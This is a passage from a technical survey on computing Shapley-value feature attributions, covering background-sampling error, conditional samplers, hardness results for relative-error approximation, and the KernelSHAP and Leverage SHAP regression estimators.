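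The choice also determines what an algorithm needs besides the model:

| Value function | Needed besides model calls | Draws per pass through $n$ features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The reference input | None |
| Interventional | Independent draws from the data, without labels | One |
| Conditional | Draws that agree with $x$ on the known features | One for each set of known features, so $n$ |

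An interventional pass can use the same background example throughout, but in a conditional pass each newly known feature changes the distribution of the missing ones. If we can draw samples that agree with $x$ on the known features, permutation sampling works as before and gives the same additive guarantee.

### The error from a finite background set

Interventional estimates can contain two errors. Software often uses one fixed background set of $K$ rows for every feature set. The first error is the difference between the estimate and the Shapley value for those $K$ rows, and arises because the algorithm samples feature sets. The second is the difference between that Shapley value and the one for the whole population, and arises because the $K$ rows are only a sample. Evaluating more feature sets reduces only the first error.

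The second error has a simple bound. Let $\phi_i^z$ be feature $i$'s baseline Shapley value with $z$ as the reference input. The value function for a background set is the average of its rows' baseline value functions, and the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. The background set's value is therefore the mean of $K$ independent quantities $\phi_i^z$, and the population's value is their expectation. For outputs in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most

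$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{K}}$$

for all $n$ features at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10 features and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.35 for 100 rows and 0.11 for 1,000. A tolerance of 0.01 takes about 120,000 rows.

Permutation sampling with a new background example for each pass avoids the split, because one bound covers both errors. It also usually makes better use of model calls. For 10 features and 100 background rows, evaluating all 1,024 feature sets takes 102,400 calls, and the same number of calls is enough for about 9,300 passes. The fixed background set gives a lower variance only if differences between background rows account for less than about 1/93 of the variance of a single recorded change. If the passes draw from a finite dataset, though, the bound applies to the value for that dataset, which can still differ from the population value. For 36,000 rows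 and 10 features, that difference is at most 0.018 by the same formula.

Errors from sampling the background are often much smaller in practice than the bound. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained credit-default predictions on a dataset with 10 features. Their budget covered every feature set, so the choice of background was the main source of error. The average Euclidean distance between explanations from 100 random rows and explanations from the full training set was 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the type of model. (For some neural networks, the model's output also differed slightly between the two runs, which adds to the distance.) An error of this size can still matter if the Shapley values are close together. For one neural network on the same data, two runs with different random backgrounds ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons.

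The variance of the SHAP values should fall in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of background rows. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, drawing 100 background sets of each size and measuring how much the SHAP values varied. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the variable, compared with the expected 10. The study used one dataset and one model. It also notes that the SHAP documentation suggests 100 random rows are enough.

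Choosing the rows more carefully helps by a constant factor. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) used kernel thinning, which picks a small subset whose distribution closely resembles that of the full data. On five datasets, its mean absolute error was 20–45% lower than that of a random subset of the same size, and it often matched random sampling with a half to a third of the rows. They also state that $v(S)$ changes by at most the model's largest output times the $L_2$ distance between smoothed densities of the subset and the full data. That bound can't serve as a guarantee, because the distance depends on the units of the features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its only feature is below 200 and 0 otherwise. If one dataset is spread evenly from 0 to 200 and the other from 200 to 400, the bound is 0.1,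 but the average outputs differ by 1.

Another common shortcut is to replace the data with the centres of $K$ clusters. In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, this made repeated runs agree closely, but on the credit data the explanations differed from those for the full training set by 0.026 to 0.051, about three to eight times as much as with random rows. So agreement between runs doesn't show that the background error is small. Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply to cluster centres or hand-picked rows, since neither is a set of independent random draws.

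### Drawing examples that match the known features

The standard way to sample from a conditional distribution is rejection sampling, which draws from the data and keeps only the examples that agree with $x$ on $S$. This works when $S$ contains only a few features. But if $S$ contains 30 independent fair bits, a draw agrees with $x$ on all of them with probability $2^{-30}$, so one usable example takes about a billion draws on average. In a random order of 100 features, the set that precedes a given feature has at least 30 members with probability 70%.

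A fixed dataset soon runs out of rows that match $x$ on the known features. If the features are independent fair bits, a million rows contain about one match on 20 of them, and with continuous features there may be no exact match at all. Including $x$ itself in the data guarantees a match but distorts the Shapley values. Once about 25 bits are known, the row for $x$ is nearly always the only match, so $v(S) = f(x)$ and every feature added later contributes 0. The features added earlier get all the credit, and some of it goes to features that the model ignores, because they help to single out the row.

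The usual remedy is to accept rows that are merely similar to $x$. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023), a strict criterion leaves few rows when there are many features to match, while a loose one loses the dependence between features that conditional values are meant to reflect. If every row counts as similar, the method computes interventional values.

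### Two distributions that give the same samples

A cleverer use of the data can't solve the problem in general. Suppose the input consists of $n$ independent fair bits and one more bit $b$. The model outputs $b$, and the input $x$ has $b = 0$. There are two possible worlds:

- In world 1, $b$ is always 0.
- In world 2, $b$ is 1 half of the time when at least $3n/4$ of the other bits match $x$. Otherwise $b$ is 0.

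A random example matches $x$ on half of the $n$ bits on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, it matches on $3n/4$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. We can therefore imagine the two worlds producing the same example on each draw, except with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. With $n = 200$, that probability is less than one in 70 billion.

The conditional Shapley values of $b$ in the two worlds are nevertheless far apart. In world 1, $v(S)$ is 0 for every set $S$, so the Shapley value of $b$ is 0. In world 2, suppose that $k$ of the other bits join before $b$. Those $k$ bits match $x$, as do about half of the remaining $n-k$, so there are about $(n+k)/2$ matches, which exceeds $3n/4$ once $k$ exceeds $n/2$. So $v(S)$ is close to 0 if fewer than half of the bits are known, and close to 1/2 if more than half are. When $b$ joins, $v$ becomes 0, because $b = 0$ in $x$. All values of $k$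 are equally likely, so $b$ contributes about 0 in half of the orders and about −1/2 in the other half. Its Shapley value is therefore about −1/4 (−0.254 for $n = 200$).

Suppose an algorithm gets within 1/8 of the correct value with probability at least 3/4 in both worlds. For large $n$, the range of estimates this accurate in world 1 doesn't overlap with the range in world 2. So the algorithm's estimate falls in the first range with probability at least 3/4 in world 1 and at most 1/4 in world 2. That difference can only come from samples containing an example with $b = 1$, and $m$ draws include such an example with probability at most $m e^{-n/8}$. This bound must be at least 1/2, so $m \ge e^{n/8}/2$, which is about 36 billion for $n = 200$.

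Extra model calls don't help, because the model is the same in both worlds and very simple. Extra computing time doesn't help either. By contrast, the interventional value of $b$ is minus the average of $b$, which is 0 in world 1 and within $10^{-11}$ of 0 in world 2.

The example is artificial, since the only dependence in world 2 is in a rare region around the input we want to explain. But conditional values are by definition averages over such regions. With 100 known bits, $v(S)$ is an average over a region with probability $2^{-100}$, and no realistic sample contains any points from it. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects this region to the available data. For example, if the features follow a joint normal distribution, 100 features have 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. A large sample is enough to estimate these accurately, and a formula then gives every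 conditional distribution.

### Learned conditional samplers

In practice, people fit a model to the data and take the conditional distributions from it. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proposed four ways to do this, which came closer to the true values than the original KernelSHAP in simulations with 3 and 10 features. Olsen and colleagues compared more methods, including generative models that produce the missing features and regressions that predict the model's output from the known features alone. Methods that assumed the correct or nearly correct form of the data distribution were generally the most accurate. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

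*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. With a separate regression for each feature set, TabPFN often beat existing methods, particularly when the explained model was smooth. It did worse with a single regression for all feature sets, probably because its training data had too few tables with whole columns missing.

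None of these methods has an error guarantee for an arbitrary data distribution. More draws reduce the sampling error but not the error in the learned distribution. Suppose that, for every $S$, the learned conditional distribution gives each event a probability within $\eta$ of the true one. For outputs in $[0,1]$, each $v(S)$ is then off by at most $\eta$, so each marginal contribution and the Shapley value are off by at most $2\eta$. Adding $2\eta$ to the additive error bound would account for this, but $\eta$ is unknown.

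Ordinary validation can't show that a regression is accurate enough for estimating Shapley values. In world 2, a regression that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error below $10^{-11}$ on new data, yet it is off by about 1/2 at $x$ when most of the bits are known. Validation error averages over typical inputs, whereas estimating a Shapley value requires accuracy at one input for nearly every set of known features. In simulations, researchers choose the distribution and can check estimates against the true values, but good results apply to real data only as far as it resembles the simulated data.

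Some methods keep the interventional approach but exclude unrealistic inputs. *RelShap* (2026) points out that this typically requires a second classifier to recognise realistic inputs, so the explanation may depend on how good that classifier is.

### Hardness of exact values for simple distributions

Computing exact conditional values can be intractable even when the data distribution is fully known and simple. Van den Broeck and colleagues studied naive Bayes distributions, in which all other features are independent given the value of one feature, and a model that outputs that one feature. They proved that deciding whether that feature's Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. They also proved that computing exact values is #P-hard when the distribution is a dataset with equally likely rows, again for models that output a single feature.

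These results don't rule out additive estimates, because in both cases $v(S)$ is easy to compute for any single set. For naive Bayes, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the output feature from the known ones. For a dataset, one scan finds the matching rows and averages the model's output over them. The difficulty comes from summing over exponentially many sets, which permutation sampling avoids. For a dataset, however, the additive guarantee applies to the dataset's own conditional values, which have the defect described above when few rows match.

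Marzouk and colleagues found that the feasibility of exact computation can depend on the value function. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that output a number, baseline and interventional values take polynomial time to compute if the features are independent, come from a dataset, or follow a hidden Markov model (a chain of unobserved states, each of which generates one feature). Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute for a dataset and #P-hard for a hidden Markov model. For a hidden Markov model, however, standard algorithms can draw the missing features given the known ones, so sampling can still estimate the conditional values to within an additive error.

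## Why relative error can be out of reach

Permutation sampling keeps the error below a fixed amount, and the number of random orders it needs barely depends on the number of features. A relative guarantee limits the error to a fraction of the Shapley value, which can be exponentially small or zero. For some simple classes of models, no fast algorithm can give this guarantee unless NP = RP, though permutation sampling is enough for others.

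### Searching for one hidden set

In the single-coalition game, where $v$ is 1 only on a hidden set of $s$ features, the Shapley values are

$$\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!} \text{ for each member}, \qquad -\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \text{ for every other feature.}$$

For $n = 20$ and $s = 10$, these Shapley values are $\pm 5.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Estimating 0 for every feature meets any practical additive tolerance but fails every relative guarantee with $\varepsilon < 1$.

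Musco and Witter compare this game with one in which $v$ is 0 on every set. A relative guarantee requires an answer of exactly 0 in the second game, so an algorithm with this guarantee has to detect whether a hidden set exists.

An algorithm that can only query $v$ needs exponentially many queries to guarantee a relative error. Suppose that someone picks the hidden set at random from all $2^n$ sets, and that the algorithm estimates one feature's value with a success probability of 3/4. It must return 0 with probability at least 3/4 if there is no hidden set, and with probability at most 1/4 if there is one. Until it queries the hidden set, it gets only zeros in both games and behaves identically. It therefore has to query the hidden set with probability at least 1/2. With $q$ queries, that probability is at most $q/2^n$, so $q \ge 2^{n-1}$, which is 524,288 for 20 features and about $6 \times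 10^{29}$ for 100. The exact calculation takes $2^n$ queries, so allowing a relative error reduces the number of queries by at most half. This bound doesn't depend on NP differing from RP or on any other unproven assumption.

Musco and Witter argue that the problem can stay hard even for an algorithm that can read the model's code. If $v$ is a Boolean circuit, finding a set on which it isn't 0 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The argument as stated has a gap, because a circuit can be 1 on many sets whose effects on the Shapley values cancel. If $v$ is 1 on every set, for instance, every Shapley value is 0, just as if $v$ were 0 everywhere.

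Suppose we add one feature $y$ to the game $v$ and define a new game that equals $v(S)$ when $y$ joins the set $S$, and 0 when $y$ is missing. The marginal contribution of $y$ to $S$ is then $v(S)$, which is never negative, so the terms in the Shapley value of $y$ cannot cancel. That value is 0 exactly when $v$ is 0 on every set. A fast relative approximation for circuits would thus solve circuit satisfiability with high probability, and NP would equal RP.

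Musco and Witter conclude that relative accuracy for each feature is an unreasonable goal, and their method, Leverage SHAP, instead bounds the squared error over all features. They compare the problem to approximating set cover, where the task is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. An approximate solution should be nearly as small as the best one, but it can use very different sets. The analogy is imperfect because readers of an explanation usually care about the individual numbers.

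### Adding a variable to a DNF formula

General circuits are a broad class, so a hardness result for them need not carry over to simple models. Arenas and colleagues proved a similar result for DNF formulas in their Proposition 8. An input that makes a DNF formula true is easy to find, because satisfying any one term is enough, but checking that the formula is true on every input is hard. A DNF formula is true on every input exactly when no input satisfies its negation, which is an AND of ORs, and satisfiability for ANDs of ORs is the standard NP-complete problem.

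The proof takes a DNF formula $F$ with $n$ variables and adds a new variable $y$ to get the model $F \lor y$. The explained input has $y = 1$, and fair coin flips fill in the missing features. Let $p_S$ be the probability that $F$ is true when the variables in $S$ are fixed to their input values.

1. If $y$ is known, the model outputs 1, so $v(S \cup \{y\}) = 1$.
2. If $y$ is missing, it is 1 half of the time. Otherwise, the output depends on $F$. So $v(S) = \frac12 + \frac12 p_S$.
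3. The marginal contribution of $y$ is therefore $\frac12(1 - p_S)$, which is never negative.

If $F$ is always true, every $p_S$ is 1 and the Shapley value of $y$ is 0. If $F$ is false on at least one input, $p_\emptyset$ is below 1 and the Shapley value is positive.

Suppose $F = a \lor \lnot b$ and the input being explained sets all variables to 1. $F$ is false only when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. When $y$ joins the empty set, it adds $\frac12 \cdot \frac14 = \frac18$, with weight $\frac13$. When $y$ joins $\{b\}$, $F$ is false half of the time, so $y$ adds $\frac14$, with weight $\frac16$. Once $a$ is known, $y$ adds nothing because $a = 1$ makes $F$ true. The Shapley value of $y$ is therefore $\frac1{24} + \frac1{24} = \frac1{12}$. Adding the term $\lnot a \land b$ to $F$ makes it always true, and the value drops to 0.

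An algorithm with a relative error guarantee can tell whether a value is 0. A fast one could therefore decide whether a DNF formula is always true, and NP would equal RP. This holds for every fixed $\varepsilon < 1$, so unless NP = RP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an error of at most 99% of the true value.

The value of $y$ can be very hard to find by sampling. Suppose $F$ has 100 variables and is false on only one input. If the explained input differs from that one in every variable, knowing any one variable guarantees that $F$ is true, so only the empty set contributes. The Shapley value of $y$ is then $2^{-101}/101$, or about $4 \times 10^{-33}$. If the explained input is the one on which $F$ is false, the value is about 1/101, and a few thousand random orders would be enough to detect it, but nobody knows beforehand which input makes $F$ false.

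### Why counting is easier

In 1989, Richard Karp and his co-authors published an FPRAS for counting the inputs that satisfy a DNF formula with $t$ terms.

1. A term that fixes $k$ of the $n$ variables has $2^{n-k}$ satisfying inputs. Add these numbers over all terms to get a total $T$, which counts some inputs several times.
2. Pick a term with probability proportional to its number of satisfying inputs, then pick one of those inputs at random.
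3. Record 1 if the chosen term is the first in the list that this input satisfies, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat, and multiply the average by $T$.

Each satisfying input contributes exactly one pair that scores 1, so the expected result is the true count. No input appears in $T$ more than $t$ times, so the average score is at least $1/t$. Relative accuracy therefore takes a feasible number of samples, even if only one input in $2^{100}$ satisfies the formula.

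The Shapley value of $y$ depends on how often $F$ is false, and a close estimate of how often $F$ is true may not give a close estimate of that. If $F$ is true on all but one of $2^{100}$ inputs, an estimate of that count within 1% can't reveal whether the exception exists. More generally, subtracting two nearly equal estimates can produce a huge relative error, and Shapley values are averages of differences.

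### Monotone formulas and cliques

The proof of Proposition 8 does not work for monotone DNF formulas, which contain no negations. If a monotone formula has no empty term, setting all variables to 0 makes it false, so it is not a tautology and the Shapley value of $y$ is positive. Arenas and colleagues show in their Theorem 9 that relative approximation is still out of reach, even if each term has at most two variables. The difficulty here is how small the value can be.

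The proof turns graphs into formulas. For a graph $G$ with $n$ nodes, let $\theta(G)$ have one variable per node and be the OR of the terms $a \land b$ for every pair of nodes without an edge between them. Each input selects the nodes whose variables equal 1. The formula is false exactly when every two selected nodes share an edge, meaning that they form a clique (the empty set and single nodes also count). So $\theta(G)$ is false on exactly as many inputs as $G$ has cliques.

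Adding the variable $y$ as before, and explaining the input where every variable is 1, gives

$$\phi_y = \frac{1}{2(n+1)} \sum_S \frac{2^{-(n-|S|)}}{\binom{n}{|S|}} \cdot C(S),$$

where $C(S)$ is the number of cliques that contain all of $S$. For three nodes with a single edge between $a$ and $b$, the cliques are the empty set, the three single nodes and $\{a, b\}$, and the formula gives $\phi_y = 29/192$, or about 0.15.

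The Shapley value of $y$ is thus a weighted count of cliques. The known hard problem concerns the size of the largest clique. The PCP theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of $c$ nodes from graphs in which no clique has more than $c/3$ nodes. A weighted count doesn't directly reveal the largest size, because many small cliques can outnumber the subsets of one large clique.

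To get around this, Arenas and colleagues replace each node with $r$ copies. Copies of the same node are all connected, and copies of different nodes are connected if the originals were. A clique of $\ell$ nodes in $G$ then corresponds to $(2^r - 1)^\ell$ cliques in the new graph, one for each way to choose a non-empty set of copies of every node in the clique. In the three-node example with $r = 10$, each single node corresponds to 1,023 cliques and the pair $\{a,b\}$ to 1,046,529. With enough copies, most cliques in the new graph come from the largest cliques in $G$.

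They prove a bound on $\phi_y$ in each case. If no clique in $G$ has more than $c/3$ nodes, then

$$\phi_y \le \frac{2^{2\lfloor c/3\rfloor r + n}}{2^{nr+1}}, \qquad \text{and if } G \text{ has a clique of } c \text{ nodes,} \qquad \phi_y \ge \frac{2^{cr}}{(nr+1)\,2^{nr+1}}.$$

For a graph with $n = 30$ nodes and $c = 15$, these become:

| Copies per node | Largest clique has at most 5 nodes | Some clique has 15 nodes |
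|---|---|---|
| 1 | No useful bound (the formula gives $2^9$) | At least $2^{-21}$ |
| 8 | At most $2^{-131}$ | At least $2^{-129}$ |
| 900 | At most $2^{-17971}$ | At least $2^{-13516}$ |

The proof uses $r = n^2$ copies, which is 900 here. The Shapley value is then at most about $10^{-5410}$ in one case and at least about $10^{-4069}$ in the other. An algorithm with any relative error below 1 could tell the two cases apart and so solve the gap-clique problem. An estimate off by a factor of $10^{600}$ in either direction would also be enough, so the proof excludes much cruder approximations than the theorem covers.

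Swapping 0 and 1 in every variable extends the result to formulas whose terms contain at most two negated variables. Arenas and colleagues also cover ANDs of clauses with at most two negated variables each, a special case of Horn formulas, for which satisfiability is easy to decide. Relative approximation can therefore be infeasible even for models whose basic logical questions are all easy to answer. Arenas and colleagues use related techniques to prove that it is also hard to decide which of two features has the larger value.

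### Neural networks and random forests

Nobody deploys a DNF formula as a credit model, but small neural networks can compute any DNF formula exactly on inputs of zeros and ones. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. An AND of $k$ variables is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_k - (k-1)),$$

because the sum exceeds $k - 1$ only when all $k$ variables are 1. For a negated variable, use $1 - x_i$ instead of $x_i$. If $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the outputs of these neurons, one for each term, the OR is

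$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - (t_1 + t_2 + \dots)),$$

which is 0 if every term is 0 and 1 otherwise. The result is a network with two hidden layers, one neuron per term plus one more, and all weights equal to $-1$, 0 or 1. The earlier example $a \lor \lnot b \lor y$ shrinks to a single neuron, $1 - \text{ReLU}(b - a - y)$.

The value function evaluates the network only on binary inputs, where it agrees with the formula, so the Shapley values are the same. A fast relative approximation for ReLU networks would therefore give one for DNF formulas, and by Theorem 9 NP would then equal RP. The same hardness result holds with a sigmoid on the output. The network has only two possible outputs on these inputs, so the sigmoid shifts and rescales the game, which multiplies every Shapley value by the same constant and leaves the relative error unchanged.

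In this construction, the second hidden layer causes the difficulty. Without it, the output is a sum of terms, so one can add up the Shapley values of the terms. These are easy to compute by hand for a term with two variables.

There is a similar divide among random forests. If a forest adds its trees' numerical outputs, exact baseline and interventional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent, so approximation is unnecessary. *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* (2024) points out that the usual proof relies on this addition, whereas many classification forests take a vote. The paper proves that computing exact values is #P-hard under majority voting.

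The relative-error result also holds for majority voting. A DNF formula with $t$ terms can be turned into a forest with one tree per term, which votes 1 if the term is true, and $t - 1$ trees that always vote 1. A majority of these $2t - 1$ trees is $t$ votes. The fixed trees supply $t - 1$ of them, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when at least one term is true.

### When sampling gives relative error

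In all these constructions, the Shapley value is tiny compared with the largest change the feature can make. Where the two are comparable, permutation sampling already gives a relative guarantee. Suppose that feature $i$'s marginal contributions all lie between 0 and $M$, and that $\phi_i \ge M/p$ for some known $p$. The multiplicative form of the Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, shows that

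$$m \ge \frac{3p}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

random orders give a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Zero values cause no trouble. If $\phi_i = 0$ and no contribution is negative, every contribution is 0, so the estimate is exactly 0. The question is for which models $p$ grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Monotone supermodular games are one such family. In these games, adding a feature never lowers $v$, and a feature's marginal contribution never shrinks as the set it joins grows. The largest contribution $M$ therefore occurs when the feature joins last, which happens in a fraction $1/n$ of orders, so $\phi_i \ge M/n$ and $p = n$. With 100 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 110,700 orders are enough for one feature, however small its value is. A Poisson regression is an example if every feature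 raises the prediction above the baseline, because its output is the exponential of a sum. If contributions never grow as the set grows, the largest occurs when the feature joins first, and the same bound holds.

Another family of games comes from database theory, with database rows as the players and the answer to a yes/no query as the payoff. Bertossi and colleagues say a query has the gap property when every Shapley value is either 0 or at least 1 divided by some polynomial in the size of the database. The property holds for any query that asks whether the database contains a group of rows matching one of several fixed patterns, such as a student, a course and a registration that links them.

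The reason is that each pattern involves at most some fixed number $k$ of rows, and extra rows never destroy a match. If a row can change the answer at all, it belongs to some smallest matching group, of size $s \le k$. The row completes that group whenever exactly the other $s - 1$ members come before it, which has probability

$$\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!} \ge \frac{1}{n^s}.$$

Its Shapley value is at least this large, so $p = n^k$ works. These queries therefore have an FPRAS, even when computing their exact values is #P-hard.

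The survey's second application is sharing out the blame for inconsistent data among the rows. Let the payoff be 1 if the chosen rows contain a conflict, for example two different addresses for the same customer number. Every conflict involves two rows, so a value is either 0 or at least $1/(n(n-1))$. With 100 rows and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, about 11 million orders suffice to estimate one row's value. The gap property doesn't help if the payoff itself is hard to compute. Suppose the payoff is instead the smallest number of rows one must delete to remove all conflicts. For some sets of rules, no fast algorithm can approximate this number closely unless NP = RP. Close relative estimates of the Shapley values are then out of reach too, because the values are never negative and sum to the payoff, so the estimates would add up to a close estimate of the payoff.

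The conflict game and the clique formula are both an OR over pairs, but only the conflict game has an FPRAS, because the two treat missing players differently. In the conflict game a missing row is absent, which corresponds to a baseline of zeros. Arenas and colleagues instead fill in missing features with coin flips. In the graph example with 900 copies of each node, there are 27,001 features, including $y$. With a baseline of zeros, $y$ changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever it joins first, which happens with probability 1/27,001, so its value is at least 1/27,001. With coin flips, about half of the 27,000 nodes are switched on before any feature is known. These almost certainly include an unconnected pair, so the average output is already so close to 1 that $y$ adds almost nothing.

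For two-variable monotone rules explained at an input of ones, whether a relative guarantee is available depends on the value function. A guarantee exists with a baseline of zeros, but Theorem 9 rules it out for a uniform background distribution. A baseline does not provide a relative guarantee for models in general, because the extra-feature argument for circuits used a fixed baseline.

### Negation and path queries

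The gap property fails once a query can require a row to be absent. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2020) gives an example that can be described as a club with sponsors. The query is true if some member sponsors a non-member. There are $2n + 1$ sponsors, each with a different protégé, and $n$ of the sponsors are already members. The players are the memberships of the other $n + 1$ sponsors and of the protégés of the $n$ existing members.

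At the start, the answer is yes. Each protégé who joins removes one reason for that answer, and each new sponsor who joins supplies a permanent one. A given new sponsor changes the answer only if all $n$ protégés have joined and none of the other $n$ new sponsors has. Just one set of players fits that description, so the value is

$$\frac{n!\,n!}{(2n+1)!} \le 2^{-n}.$$

For $n = 10$, the Shapley value is $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$. This is almost the single-coalition game again, written as an ordinary database query. Reshef and colleagues prove that values can be exponentially small for practically every query of this type with a negated condition.

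Sampling fails on small values, but another algorithm might succeed. To rule this out, Reshef and colleagues construct particular queries for which it is NP-complete to decide whether a row's value is 0. In one of them, rows encode a logical formula, and a variable counts as true if its row is present. The query's answer is yes whenever some clause fails or one special row is present. The special row can therefore change the answer only if some choice of rows satisfies every clause.

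The club query and this one each use a table both positively and negatively. Reshef and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a Shapley value is 0 if the query uses each table in only one of these ways. They left open whether a relative approximation exists for such queries. Bertossi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no query with negation is known to lack the gap property and still have an FPRAS.

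Relative error can be out of reach even without negation. A path query tests whether a network contains a route from one point to another whose labels match a pattern, and the players are the network's links. Adding a link never destroys a route, so these games are monotone. Khalil and Kimelfeld (2022) show in *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* that there is an FPRAS if the pattern allows only finitely many label sequences, but that deciding whether a link's value is above 0 is NP-complete if it allows infinitely many.

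In the finite case, routes have a maximum length, so the smallest matching groups have a maximum size, and the gap property follows as before. For the infinite case, consider the query that accepts any route. A link matters exactly when it lies on a route that never visits the same point twice. In a network of one-way links, that requires a route from the start to the link and another from the link to the destination with no point in common, and deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete. For a single pattern, computing the exact values is already #P-hard when the pattern allows a sequence of three labels. A pattern that allows only one such sequence therefore has an FPRAS but no known fast exact algorithm.

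### What the hardness results cover

These worst-case theorems show that no single fast algorithm works for every formula or network in a class. They don't establish whether a particular estimate for one trained network is accurate, and they don't apply to small problems, where software can evaluate every feature set.

The hard cases are also very different from networks in use. For the graph with 30 nodes, the ReLU construction has hundreds of millions of neurons. The relevant Shapley values are below $10^{-4000}$ in at least one of the two cases, while the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$. Training might never produce such a network, though no theorem guarantees that.

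Relative error is hard to guarantee in the theoretical sense only for values smaller than any inverse polynomial in the number of features, but it can be impractical for larger values too when an input has many features. If a language model's output is a probability and its prompt has 10,000 tokens, an equal split would give each token at most 0.0001. Estimating one such value to within 10% takes 74 billion random orders by Hoeffding's inequality (with $\delta = 0.05$), at 10,001 model calls each if every pass covers the whole prompt. The number of calls is polynomial in the number of tokens, but far too large to be practical.

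The results for formulas and networks also assume that NP ≠ RP, which nobody has proved. The $2^{n-1}$ bound for the single-coalition game needs no such assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that learn about the model by querying it. Proposition 8 and Theorem 9 assume that fair coin flips set the missing features, and a different value function can remove the difficulty, as in the conflict game.

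An additive guarantee can still give a relative bound for a single feature once its estimate is known. If the estimate is 0.05 and the additive tolerance is 0.01, the true value lies between 0.04 and 0.06, so the relative error is at most 25%. If the estimate is 0.005 with the same tolerance, the true value could be 0, so no relative bound follows.

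## Regression estimators and error over the whole attribution vector

Regression estimators use each model output to estimate the values of all features at once, whereas permutation sampling uses each output for at most two. The guarantees for regression estimators bound the error of the whole attribution vector in a norm, rather than the additive error of each feature. The best known one is KernelSHAP, which is part of Lundberg and Lee's SHAP library.

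### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

Suppose we approximate a game by a simple sum. Each feature $i$ gets a number $x_i$, and the prediction for a set $S$ is $v(\text{none}) + \sum_{i \in S} x_i$. The numbers must sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, which makes the prediction exact for the empty set and the full set. For the other $2^n - 2$ sets, we choose the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error

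$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\Big(v(S) - v(\text{none}) - \sum_{i\in S} x_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Charnes and his co-authors proved in 1988 that the minimiser is the vector of Shapley values. In the earlier model $x_1 + x_2x_3$, all six sets have weight 1/6. The Shapley values (1, 0.5, 0.5) overpredict by 0.5 on four of the sets and are exact on the other two, for a weighted squared error of 1/6. The vector (1, 0.9, 0.1) also sums to 2, but its weighted squared error is 0.27.

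The full regression has one row for every set, so solving it takes as many model calls as the direct calculation. KernelSHAP solves it on a sample of rows:

1. Evaluate the model with no features and with all features.
2. Draw $m$ sets, each with probability proportional to $w(|S|)$.
3. Evaluate the model on each set.
4. Find the $x_i$ with the smallest squared error on these sets, subject to the same constraint on their sum. The errors need no weights here, because the sampling already favours the sets with large weights.

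For years, the theory covered only the limit of many samples. Ian Covert and Su-In Lee proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) that the estimates converge to the Shapley values. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased, because the solution multiplies the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector that depends on the same sampled sets. They built an unbiased variant, but in their experiment KernelSHAP had almost no bias and a much lower variance, so they recommended the original. Mayer and Wüthrich showed in *Shapley Values* (2025) that the errors approach a normal distribution. Neither result gives the number of sampled sets needed for a given error.

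### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter replaced them with leverage scores, which measure how much a single row can influence a regression. The leverage score of row $a$ of a matrix $A$ is $a(A^\top A)^+a^\top$, where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. It lies between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means the regression must fit that data point exactly.

Computing the scores directly would require all $2^n - 2$ rows, but they have a simple formula. To remove the constraint on the sum, write each $x_i$ as an equal share of $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$ plus a deviation. The row for a set of size $s$ then has the entry $\sqrt{w(s)}\,(1 - s/n)$ for each feature in the set and $-\sqrt{w(s)}\,s/n$ for each of the others. For the matrix $A$ of these rows, $A^\top A$ is $1/n$ times a projection, so the leverage score is $n$ times the row's squared length:

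$$n \cdot w(s)\cdot\frac{s(n-s)}{n} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The leverage scores of all sets of one size sum to 1, so sampling by leverage score means picking a size from 1 to $n-1$ at random and then a random set of that size. With 100 features, 2% of the sampled sets have size 1 or 99, compared with 20% in KernelSHAP.

The full algorithm, Leverage SHAP, also pairs each set with its complement and never draws the same pair twice:

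1. Reserve two model calls for the empty set and the full set.
2. Divide the remaining calls equally among the set sizes. If a size has fewer sets than its share, take all of them and divide the surplus among the other sizes.
3. Include each pair of complementary sets independently, with the probability that gives these numbers on average.
4. Evaluate the model on both members of each pair, and weight each row by $w(s)$ divided by its probability of inclusion.
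5. Solve the least-squares problem for the deviations and add the equal share to each.

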